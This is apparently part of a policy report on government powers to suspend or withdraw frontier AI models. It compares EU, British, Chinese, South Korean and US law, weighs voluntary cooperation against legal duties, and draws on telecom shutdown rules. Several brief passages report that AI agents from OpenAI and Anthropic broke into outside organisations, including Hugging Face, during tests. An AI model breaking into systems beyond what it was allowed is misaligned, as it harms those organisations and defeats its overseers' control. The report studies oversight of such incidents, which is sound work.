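Evaluators in the European Union can obtain far more access than CAISI's voluntary agreements guarantee. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows them to demand the weights, the hosting infrastructure and every level of access the developer's own employees have. They can also require the developer to switch off logs that would reveal what they are testing.

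### How long it takes, and what the Commission can skip

| Step | Ordinary case | In an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | 3 weeks (assumed) | Can be skipped |
| Evaluation | 6 weeks (assumed) | Can be skipped for restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Dialogue and commitments | 3 weeks (assumed) | Can be skipped |
| Developer's right to be heard | 10 working days (legal minimum) | Can follow the measure |
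| Decision | 1 week (assumed) | 1 to 3 days (assumed) |
| Total | About 15 weeks | 1 to 3 days |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) establishes a right to be heard, which the AI Act extends to model developers. If urgency prevents a hearing before a measure is imposed, the developer gets one as soon as possible afterwards, followed by a prompt review. Every measure must state its exact grounds. The EU's Court of Justice can review the measure, which stays in force during an appeal unless the court suspends it.

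The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The only condition for restricting or withdrawing the model is that the measure be necessary and appropriate. On a literal reading, officials could therefore take a model off the market faster than they could demand a better filter. However, EU law generally requires measures to be proportionate, and "restrict" might be broad enough to cover switching off one dangerous function.

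The implementing regulation, in force since August 10, adds interim measures. The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. It must also make a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act. That finding could be disputed if, for example, someone published a jailbreak for a model with good safeguards. The developer could argue that it had complied with every duty, while the Commission could argue that the jailbreak showed the safeguards were inadequate.

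The interim power is also open to legal challenge. The Commission created it in a procedural regulation, whereas the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, itself gives the Commission a similar power. The AI Act's list of finable conduct doesn't mention interim measures, and the procedural regulation sets no expiry date for them. The Commission would have a stronger legal basis if it also cited Article 93 in the same decision.

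So far, the Commission has moved at an ordinary regulator's pace. It sent its first formal information requests on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On October 14, twelve weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations. The companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). The break-ins were over by then, so the Commission had less reason to hurry than it would during an attack.

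Lawyers quoted by Constantin argue that the Act's research exemption puts the tests outside the Commission's powers. The exemption should matter less for a model already on sale, and staffing may matter more. The evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so keeping a single post staffed around the clock would occupy over a tenth of the unit.

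The Commission also prefers to start with technical dialogue with developers, which its guidance, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, calls a "first tool of choice". In September, however, a spokesman publicly mentioned recalling models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Such a threat may get a developer to act before the Commission begins formal legal action.

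Italy's data protection authority has already acted at emergency speed, using a different law. On March 30, 2023, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day. The authority published conditions for lifting the order in April, and the service returned on April 28. Data protection law would be little use against a jailbreak that exposes nobody's data, but the case shows that a developer can cut off one country quickly. But Italians could still reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network, which makes a user appear to be somewhere else. Attackers in the EU would do the same after an EU withdrawal, and attackers elsewhere would still have direct access.

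### The Digital Services Act's crisis mechanism

The Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines and includes a crisis procedure. The Commission can use it when extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a large part of it. A board of national regulators must first recommend action, according to Prighter's copy of the text, *Article 36 Crisis response mechanism*. The Commission can then require the largest services to assess whether they contribute to the threat, take measures against it and report back.

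The company chooses the measures. If the Commission finds them inadequate, it can require the company to review them, but the article does not let it dictate a replacement. According to DSA Observatory's *The DSA's crisis approach*, a company could apparently complete the review and keep its original choice, although the Commission would probably influence the result behind the scenes.

The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, which made it subject to this tier of the law. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the duties apply to ChatGPT's search function. They probably don't cover the programming interface, through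 which an attacker could use the same model.

The mechanism would suit a chatbot that gave millions of people false evacuation advice during a flood, but it is a poor way to withdraw a jailbroken model. Its limits on the Commission are still worth copying. The Commission must publish its decision, and the required actions can last no more than three months, extendable by up to three more. An early draft had no time limit and let the Commission declare a crisis alone, until 38 civil society organisations objected. Article 93 has neither the time limit nor the duty to publish.

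The same law encourages voluntary crisis protocols, in which platforms name a contact for emergencies. According to eucrim, the Commission is preparing one for major incidents of information manipulation. A similar protocol for AI could include the contact directory and request form needed to withdraw a model.

### Britain

At the start of 2026, no British law gave ministers a dedicated power to order an AI model withdrawn. UK AISI is part of a government department and has no statutory powers of its own, so it can't demand access, order a repair or fine anyone. It can test models that developers choose to share, tell them what it finds, advise ministers and publish its results. In an emergency, its director would have to rely on the developer's goodwill, though a minister could add political pressure.

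The broadest fallback is the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. If an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, ministers can make temporary regulations with almost the force of an Act of Parliament. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life and disruption of water, energy, money or health services. Attacks on hospitals using a jailbroken model could qualify, and ministers could then prohibit a company from offering the model in Britain.

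Ministers would have to show that the need was urgent and that existing laws were inadequate or too slow. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. Breaking them can bring up to three months in prison or a fine. No government had used this part of the Act by the end of 2025, including during the Covid pandemic, so officials would be using it for the first time, and against a company whose servers and executives are mostly abroad.

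In urgent cases, Britain's data protection regulator can order a company to stop processing personal data on 24 hours' notice. As in Italy, such an order could take a chatbot offline, but only for a breach of data protection law.

The UK Parliament has considered two relevant bills. In March 2025, Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, reintroduced a private member's bill to create an AI Authority, which would coordinate existing regulators. The bill contained no emergency shutdown power. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025 and debated by MPs in January 2026, comes closer to providing one. As introduced, it would let a minister direct regulated companies to act against a threat to national security, with fines of up to £17 million or 10 percent of worldwide turnover.

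That bill regulates essential services, data centres, cloud companies and some of their suppliers, but not frontier developers as such. A minister might be able to direct a British data centre that was running a dangerous model, but the developer could serve British users from Ireland or Virginia instead. Adding hosted frontier models to the list of regulated services would close that gap and would need far less new law than a separate AI bill.

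### China

Chinese regulators can order a provider to suspend a service under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued the measures with six other agencies. The responsible agency can warn a provider and order it to correct a violation by a deadline. It can order a suspension if the provider refuses or if the circumstances are serious.

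Providers also have duties that apply without an order. When they discover illegal content, they must stop generating and transmitting it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. If someone uses the service for illegal activity, providers must warn that user, limit functions, or suspend or end access. The Cyberspace Administration can have other organisations block access within China to foreign services that break the rules.

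The measures set no expiry date for a suspension and no test for lifting one. They also count political speech as illegal content, so the same power that could stop a dangerous cyber tool could be used to suspend a model for producing criticism of the government. That is a reason to be careful about copying the power, even though it is probably the quickest of those compared here.

China's emergency guidance also sets more specific deadlines. Under incident reporting rules in force since November 2025, most network operators must report a sufficiently serious cybersecurity incident to the provincial internet regulator within four hours. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. The Cyberspace Administration takes reports by telephone on 12387. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has also published an emergency response guide for generative AI services, which advises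 providers but creates no power to order a withdrawal.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. It lets the minister of science and ICT investigate companies and order them to stop or correct violations of certain duties. Such an order could require a company to suspend a service if the service itself is the violation. The minister has no separate power to suspend a model that is dangerous but lawful.

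South Korea requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and to have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. Large foreign companies must also appoint a representative in the country, to whom officials can send an order. But the maximum fine for ignoring an order is 30 million won (about $20,000), which a frontier developer would earn in seconds or minutes. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

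A request to a foreign developer has worked in South Korea. In February 2025, the country's privacy regulator recommended that the Chinese company DeepSeek suspend its app while it fixed problems with its handling of personal data. DeepSeek agreed, and new downloads stopped on February 15 and resumed on April 28. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open. This was a mild restriction, and a developer might have refused a stricter one.

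| Power | Who decides | Condition for acting | Limit on duration | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Measure is necessary and appropriate | None stated | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU crisis mechanism | Commission, after a board's recommendation | Serious threat to public security or health | 3 months, plus an extension of up to 3 | 6% of turnover |
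| British emergency regulations | Ministers | Urgent need that other laws can't meet | 30 days, with approval by Parliament | 3 months in prison or a fine |
| Chinese interim measures | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Refusal to correct a violation, or serious circumstances | None stated | Depends on other laws |
| South Korean AI Basic Act | Minister of science and ICT | Violation found by an investigation | None stated | 30 million won |

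### When the decision comes from another country

None of these powers would have helped a government that wanted to keep access to Fable 5 in June. Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 10:21 pm London time (11:21 pm in Brussels). According to Willison's log, access ended just before 3 am London time, when few British or European officials would have been awake.

The detailed press accounts of that day mention no advance notice to an allied government. Private calls may have taken place, but Kessler testified that there was no interagency review, which makes it less likely that American diplomats had time to arrange any. The US government also had no evident legal duty to warn its allies, or to give hospitals in Britain and agencies in Seoul more notice than other customers.

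European officials got little better notice after the July break-ins. OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed the Commission by July 31, Foo (2026) reported for Reuters. But Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's incident from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, on the Chinese business news site Yicai). Both accounts can be true if the briefing came after the post. By September, according to Cornelißen, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so European officials may now be able to check a warning themselves.

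No public agreement sets up an emergency channel for one government to ask a developer in another country to restrict a model. The international network of AI safety institutes, which includes the American, British, South Korean and EU bodies, was designed for research and joint testing. Its members know one another, which would help in an emergency outside working hours, but these contacts don't oblige them to pass on a request.

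Police cooperation offers better precedents. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime requires each member country to staff a contact point around the clock for urgent help with investigations, such as preserving data before someone deletes it. Under a separate agreement in force since 2022, British authorities investigating serious crimes can send orders for data directly to American companies, without going through an American court. Both arrangements cover evidence rather than switching off a service, but they show that governments can agree beforehand on who may contact a foreign company and for what.

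Suppose UK AISI confirms at 2 am that attackers are using an American model against British hospitals. Its duty officer could send the same written request to the developer and to CAISI. The developer could immediately start blocking suspicious accounts or British access, since Britain has the better claim to decide what happens in its own territory. For a worldwide withdrawal, CAISI would have one hour to object and give reasons. If it did not object, the developer could decide for itself whether to withdraw the model. If it did, Britain would have only its own laws to rely on, and these might not stop attackers using the model from a third country.

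Notice in the other direction would be simpler. A government planning to end access worldwide should call its partners' duty officers before the cut-off and tell them which models will stop, when, and whether hospitals or other essential services can apply for an exemption. At ten minutes a call, one official could reach ten governments in 100 minutes, and in June more than four and a half hours passed between the letter and the cut-off. When a leak would help an attacker, the caller could withhold the reason, since a hospital doesn't need it to switch to another model.

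## Choosing between voluntary cooperation and a legal duty

A government with the power to order a model offline may still prefer to ask the developer, and a government without a suitable power has to ask. How much either can rely on asking depends on how developers respond to such requests. Besides the Fable 5 suspension, two cases from 2026 have fairly exact dates.

### OpenAI's staggered release of GPT-5.6

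In June, the offices of the national cyber director and the White House science adviser asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The date of the first request isn't public. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that Sam Altman told his staff on June 24 that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Altman spoke to Howard Lutnick the same day. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

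The limited preview began on June 26. OpenAI gave officials the names of customers, and officials gave feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. The public got the model on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. In an interview that day, Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Scott Bessent (*Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials*, Fortune, 2026).

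OpenAI complied reluctantly. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it said that this kind of process kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders and should not become "the long-term default". It went along because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks. The request was also easy to grant because nobody was using GPT-5.6 yet, so no hospital or bank lost a service. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether OpenAI would withdraw a model that millions of people relied on.

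### xAI and Grok's sexualised images

Around the start of 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on his social network X, to undress people in photographs, including children, without their consent. On January 2, Grok's account admitted lapses in its safeguards and promised an urgent fix, according to Reuters' *UK demands answers from Grok over AI misuse* (2026). On January 5, Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X and gave it until January 9 to explain itself. Ofcom (2026) says X replied on time.

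X's first change that week was to limit the image tool to paying subscribers. The prime minister's office said this merely turned unlawful images into "a premium service" but proved that X could move quickly, as The Week's *Why X could face UK ban over Grok deepfake nudes* reported. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on January 12, and two days later X introduced technical limits on some sexualised images, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, cites reports that on the morning of January 15 people in Britain, France and Belgium could still generate pictures of real people in swimwear. Ofcom welcomed the new limits that day and kept its investigation open.

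Ofcom had legal powers to rely on as well as goodwill. It can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue and, in the worst cases, ask a court to make internet providers block a site. But before it can require a change, it has to gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and consider the company's reply. Ten days after its first contact, it had a partial fix and an open investigation, so the case is evidence against slow legal duties as well as against xAI.

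| What officials wanted | Request | First change | Change that met the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic to cut off one Mythos customer | Some weeks before June 12 | Quickly, according to a source close to Anthropic | The same |
| OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 | By June 24 | June 26 | June 26 |
| xAI and X to stop Grok's sexualised images | January 5 | Paid-only access the same week | None by January 15 |
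| Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline | June 12, 1 pm | None before the order | June 12, 9:59 pm, after the order |

In these four cases, developers fairly readily dropped a customer and postponed a launch, but resisted when officials wanted to restrict or withdraw a product that people were already using. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, especially because governments and companies have little reason to publicise private requests that worked.

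### The arguments for voluntary terms

The Trump administration has stuck to voluntary terms. As recently as December 3, its task force was adding deadlines to an accord that remains nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told a security conference in August that regulation would strangle the industry and be "obsolete 48 hours after" it was finished, as CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026) reports. He prefers a network of contacts that can adapt when something happens.

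He has a point about technical thresholds, because other tools catch up within months and a legislature would take far longer to change a number. But most parts of an emergency procedure, such as who may call, how soon the company must answer and when the measure ends, rarely need updating. A law could settle those and leave the thresholds to an annex that the testing institute updates.

Voluntary cooperation can also be faster, because a company can act before anyone drafts a legal document, but only if it agrees with the request. Officials spent much of June 12 arguing with Anthropic, and the models went offline less than five hours after the written order.

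Voluntary cooperation also encourages candour. Engineers will tell a partner about a half-understood problem that they might keep from an inspector who can fine them, and they can build technical trust over months of joint testing. The James Madison Institute, a think tank, points out that developers already give models to CAISI before release and could share new ones a few weeks early without any new law. Google did something like this in July with its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, according to Forlini.

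The GPT-5.6 talks show that voluntary candour is useful but limited. While OpenAI's experts were answering CAISI's questions in Washington, the company was running the tests from which its agents later broke into Hugging Face. Its staff had seen warning signs since late May, including one four days before the public release. It isn't clear from the published accounts whether anybody told CAISI about them. The experts in Washington may not have known, since OpenAI's leaders hadn't grasped what the agents were doing. Even a cooperative company can't report a problem it hasn't understood, and nothing made public gave CAISI a right to inspect the internal tests itself.

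A legal duty doesn't have to stop people from being candid about safety problems. American aviation is heavily regulated, yet since 1976 pilots have sent confidential safety reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. Their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, generally waives penalties for accidental violations that pilots report within ten days. A similar promise could cover engineers who report a near miss with a model.

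The last argument for voluntary terms is that officials could abuse a legal duty for political ends. The James Madison Institute warns that a regulatory choke point will "inevitably become a tool of political power" for whoever inherits it. Supporters of a duty should take this argument most seriously, because the officials who use a law may be nothing like those who wrote it. But officials can also abuse informal power, which has fewer limits. After the June suspension, it was hard to tell whether officials feared the model or wanted to crush a company they disliked, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. A published test and a record of the evidence would have made their motives easier to judge.

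Secrecy also undermines cooperation. Companies that the White House hasn't briefed on its unpublished framework may stay out because they don't know enough about it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

### The arguments for a duty

A legal duty still applies when cooperation is expensive. Withdrawing its best model costs a developer money every hour, and some of the customers who leave won't come back. Its executives may also think the evidence is weak, as Anthropic's did in June, so a voluntary system can fail even when everyone acts in good faith. An article in Just Security, a legal journal, made a related criticism of the June executive order, arguing that its main flaw was leaving pre-release review voluntary.

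A legal duty could also apply equally to rival developers. If one company blocks a dangerous use and its competitor doesn't, attackers will switch, and so will some honest customers. In the summer of 2026, two developers with models of roughly similar cyber ability were treated differently. Anthropic's Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days and its Mythos 5 for about 14, while OpenAI had to stagger a launch over 13 days. Anthropic's models had already been released, which explains part of the difference. Without a published standard, nobody outside the government can tell whether the rest was justified. A statute wouldn't guarantee equal treatment, because an order against one model would still burden only one company. For equal treatment, officials would have to run the same test on competing models and act on those that fail it.

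The argument that a legal duty would protect developers from liability is only partly convincing. Many commercial contracts excuse a supplier when a government order stops it from performing, but may not excuse one that voluntarily complies with a request, so a developer's lawyers might prefer an order. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, notes that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 may protect companies that share information about cyber threats. That protection wouldn't cover a company that switched off a customer's service. A contract that allows emergency suspension would solve most of the problem without legislation. Shareholder claims are a smaller worry, because American courts rarely second-guess directors who make an informed decision in good faith.

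Refusing has legal risks too. Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary frameworks tend to become the standard of care, which is the level of caution courts expect of a reasonable company. If a developer rejected a request and an attack followed, an injured customer might quote the request in court.

A legal duty can also bring review, as its supporters say, but how much review a company gets depends on what the legislature writes into the power. The June letter to Anthropic was fully binding and came with almost no way to challenge it. A request offers even less review, because the company has formally made its own choice and there is no decision to appeal.

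Each abrupt binding order could also make later ones less effective by pushing customers towards models that governments cannot withdraw, a drawback officials may overlook. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, argues that customers learned from the suspension not to depend on American frontier models for anything essential. More companies, even in the United States, were talking about open models, the most capable of which are Chinese. Businesses can run those on their own computers, beyond the reach of a withdrawal order.

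### When a request works as an order

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the American arrangements are voluntary in name only. The think tank concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but says that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. It argues that the export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer, and that OpenAI's agreement two weeks later showed the threat had worked.

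When reporters wrote that the administration had given GPT-5.6 a green light, a White House official replied in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official pointed to the June executive order, whose section on frontier models disclaims any licensing requirement.

The official was right about the law, since no statute required OpenAI to get approval. A second article in Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a permit system that no statute authorizes. But OpenAI itself said it had received a green light from government leadership, according to Fortune, and Lutnick reportedly wanted his colleagues' approval before the launch. These accounts make it hard to believe that the decision rested entirely with the company.

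The claim that fear explains OpenAI's agreement is less well supported. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic lost its models. The think tank infers the threat's effect from the order of events, and OpenAI might have agreed anyway. Still, the criticism crosses party lines. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute spoke of "de facto licensing" to Semafor, and Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, made a similar complaint about an informal regime with no consistent rules.

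A polite request can have the force of an order if refusing it risks a larger loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that delaying a launch costs a developer $100 million and that an export control letter would cost it $600 million. If only money matters, the developer should agree to the delay whenever it thinks refusal has more than a one in six chance of bringing the letter. A reasonable executive might have put that chance close to zero before June 12, but not two weeks later, even if no official had mentioned a penalty.

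The penalty can also come from another part of the government. Anthropic received a supply chain risk label after its contract dispute with the Defense Department. Such a label can make a company lose business with defence contractors as well as with the Pentagon. OpenAI signed a contract for classified work a day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress. A developer weighing a request to withdraw a model now has to consider its government contracts, regardless of what the official making the request intends.

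Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that officials had probably retaliated against the company for criticising them in public. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation while it considered the case. The dispute was still in the federal courts after the White House finished its framework in August, according to the Center for American Progress. So a company can win at least temporary relief from retaliation, but the lawsuits take months, and most businesses would rather not sue a major customer.

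### What American courts say about informal pressure

US courts allow the government to persuade private parties to suppress speech, but not to coerce them. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent distributors lists of books it found objectionable, thanked them in advance for cooperating, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The commission had no power to ban a book, but the Supreme Court treated the notices as unconstitutional censorship because distributors could hardly ignore them.

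In 2015, an appeals court stopped an Illinois sheriff from pressing Visa and Mastercard to cut off Backpage, a website with adult advertisements. Both companies had cut it off within days of his letter. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court let the National Rifle Association sue a New York financial regulator who, the group alleged, had hinted to insurers that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with it. Judges in such cases consider the official's tone, whether the official has power over the company, whether the official mentioned consequences, and whether the company took the words as a threat.

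These precedents would give AI developers only limited help, because they protect speech. If an official threatened a company's export licences unless its chatbot stopped criticising the president, the company would have a strong case. If the official wanted the model to stop writing attacks on hospital software, a court might well treat the request as being about dangerous conduct, even though the model produces text.

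Users would have an even harder time in court. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users whose posts had been restricted accused the Biden administration of pressuring the platforms. The Supreme Court ruled that they had no standing to sue, partly because the platforms had their own reasons for moderating posts. A customer who lost GPT-5.6 for two weeks would face the same difficulty, since OpenAI could say it had wanted more testing anyway.

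Governments could remove some of the ambiguity by stating on the request form whether officials are relying on a legal power and, if they aren't, that the company may refuse without penalty. This wouldn't stop a vindictive official from retaliating, but the company, and later a judge, would have a written assurance to hold the official to.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic want

Both companies asked for binding federal rules in June, before the suspension. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines OpenAI's proposal clause by clause. The proposal would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release and developers to hire outside auditors every year. But CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Federal rules would also replace state laws on the same risks. Khan concludes that the evaluation requirement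 would bind only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. She also warns that Congress could override working state laws years before the federal tests exist.

Anthropic published its framework eight days after OpenAI's. It proposes testing modelled on the FAA's and would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that fails. Reversing a deployment effectively means withdrawing a model already in use. According to Khan's dates, Anthropic proposed this on June 10, two days before Lutnick's letter, so its objection to the letter can't have been to withdrawal powers as such.

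Each proposal partly serves the company that made it. OpenAI's would keep a slow or hostile agency from delaying a product indefinitely, while Anthropic's would require every competitor to show the kind of caution that Anthropic advertises. Only Anthropic's deals directly with a danger that appears after release, because the evaluations in OpenAI's proposal cannot stop a launch and give officials no way to withdraw a model afterward.

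### A narrow order behind voluntary terms

Voluntary cooperation and a legal duty can work together. Developers and testing institutes would keep their voluntary agreements, contacts and joint tests, which would handle most problems. The government could issue a statutory order in the rare case where a company refuses to cooperate and the danger is grave. The Center for American Progress supports a similar temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

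The possibility of an order makes every request a threat to some extent, but the kind of threat depends on the legal power behind it. Under an open-ended power such as export controls, the chance that refusal brings an order depends largely on how officials feel about the company, whereas under a narrow power it depends mostly on the evidence. A developer subject to a narrow power could refuse a poorly supported request with some confidence, because officials would have to defend any order before a judge within days. It would also have good reason to agree at once to a well-supported request, since refusal would likely lead to a lawful order.

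If this power had existed on June 12, Commerce would have had to send Anthropic its evidence along with the 5:21 pm order. A judge would have heard both sides and seen Anthropic's tests on weaker models by Monday, June 15. The order would have lapsed on June 19 unless she found that the danger continued. Judges often defer to the government on national security, so she might have upheld the order. Even then, Anthropic would have known within three days what it had to disprove or fix.

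Congress would need to stop officials from using export controls to address the same danger, as the FRONTIER Act tries to do, or officials would keep using them because they are easier. The threshold for using the emergency power should also be high. Grok's images harmed the people in them, but the right response was faster enforcement of ordinary law. If an emergency power covered every kind of unlawful output, a government could use it whenever a chatbot embarrassed a powerful person.

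Developers may share less with CAISI if its findings can lead to an order, which is a harder problem to solve. The statute could require officials to reproduce the danger on the version the public uses, and forbid them to rely only on tests of models with their safeguards removed. Little would be lost, because those tests exaggerate what ordinary users can do. Keeping the tester and the person who signs the order in separate offices would also help. Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, told Nolan that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". A civilian agency seems right for issuing the order, even when some of the evidence comes from the NSA.

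## Borrowing from telecommunications emergency rules

Phone and internet companies already have emergency duties like those governments are considering for AI developers. A few of the rules let officials switch service off, but most are meant to keep it running or to restore it first for the people who need it most.

### Standard Operating Procedure 303

After bombers attacked London's transport system in July 2005, US authorities shut off mobile service in four New York road tunnels because they feared similar attacks. They did not warn the carriers or the public. *Termination of Cellular Networks During Emergency Situations*, by NSTAC, a committee of industry executives that advises the president, describes the disorder this caused when people badly needed their phones.

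The committee asked for a simple process that would let the government "speak with one voice". On March 9, 2006, federal officials approved Standard Operating Procedure 303 (SOP 303). A state's homeland security adviser, the adviser's designee, or the operations centre of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) decides whether to stop service. A shutdown can cover anything from one tunnel to a whole metropolitan area. The official contacts the National Coordinating Center, a federal office that works with carriers. That office confirms that the request is genuine, asks a prepared series of questions to establish whether the shutdown is necessary, and notifies the carriers in the area. It uses a similar process to restore service once it determines that the shutdown is no longer needed.

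The central office is the part most worth copying. If 50 state advisers each had to reach and convince five carriers directly, they would need 250 working relationships, but a central office reduces that to 55. AI developers will face the same problem if California and other states get their own shutdown powers. However, an outage or an impostor at the central office could affect every request, so carriers and developers still need a second way to check requests.

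SOP 303 is weaker as a legal instrument. Court documents quoted by Clabough (2015) in *DHS Ordered to Explain Secret Plan to Shut Down Phone Service* describe it as a "unified voluntary process", so it conveys a shutdown request but doesn't by itself oblige carriers to comply. NSTAC's description includes no role for a judge, no time limit on a shutdown and no deadline for restoring service.

The public knows little more because DHS fought to keep the text secret. EPIC, a privacy group, requested the procedure and its list of questions in July 2012. DHS first replied that it could find no such records. A federal judge ruled in November 2013 that DHS had to release the procedure, but an appeals court reversed that decision in February 2015. According to the Department of Justice's *Elec. Privacy Info. Center v. DHS* (2015), the government argued that publication would help bombers get around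 the procedure and let impostors pose as officials by copying the verification methods. The appeals court agreed that DHS could withhold "much, if not all" of the text. DHS released a version with some newly disclosed passages in July 2015, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2016.

The courts decided only what the freedom of information law required, not whether a shutdown under SOP 303 would be lawful. Bankston (2012), writing for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called the procedure "flatly unconstitutional" because of its effect on free speech.

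For AI, the ruling is a good argument for keeping phone numbers and verification codes in a private annex, but a weaker one for hiding the questions that officials must answer. A bomber might learn something from the telecommunications questions, but a hacker gains little from knowing that officials have to reproduce a jailbreak before asking for a withdrawal. NSTAC published who may request a shutdown and who verifies it.

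In August 2011, officials of BART, the San Francisco area's rail system, cut off mobile service in four stations for three hours to prevent a protest over a police shooting. Accounts conflict on whether they used SOP 303. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says BART "supposedly" did, while Clabough reported in 2015 that there was no documented use of the procedure. Either way, the people asking were real officials, so stopping them would have required someone to ask what danger to life the protest posed, as well as checking their identity.

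### The president's powers under section 706

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *War powers of President*, gives the president much broader authority. During a war, he can order carriers to give priority to messages essential to national defence. He can also close radio stations, including mobile networks, after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a disaster or another national emergency. To close wired facilities, such as those that carry internet traffic, he must proclaim a war or a threat of war.

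The wired power expires six months after the war or threat ends, or earlier if both houses of Congress vote to end it. The government must compensate owners whose facilities it takes over. But the president needs no approval from Congress to invoke the power, and the Act doesn't define "war" or "national emergency" narrowly enough to restrain him, according to JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025). Courts might not restrain him either. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law found that most of the relevant decisions are over a century old and extremely deferential.

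A 2020 bill would have narrowed the president's power under section 706. As the Office of Rep. Eshoo's *The Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act* explains, the president could have acted only against an imminent and specific threat, by the least restrictive means, and would have had to notify congressional leaders within 12 hours. The bill would have added these limits as new subsections, but a copy of the U.S. Code checked in April 2026 does not contain them, so they are not law.

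Section 706 would be a poor tool for withdrawing an AI model. The president could argue that the cables serving a data centre are a wired facility, but shutting them down would cut off every other customer in the building, and the developer could run the model somewhere else. Congress could still use the limits Eshoo proposed in a law on AI shutdowns.

### Reporting lost service

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, created its outage reporting system in 2004. It was responding to the damage that the September 11, 2001, attacks did to phone networks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cellular Network Outage Reporting and Restoration During Disasters*.

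The rules in force in August 2026, set out in the eCFR's *Disruptions to Communications*, generally apply to an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and could affect 900,000 user-minutes (for example, 30,000 people for 30 minutes). Most carriers then have 120 minutes from discovery to send the FCC a short notice, 72 hours to send a first report and 30 days to send a final one. An authorised employee must swear that the final report is true. Internet telephone companies get more time for the first notice. The FCC presumes the reports are confidential but can share them with state agencies.

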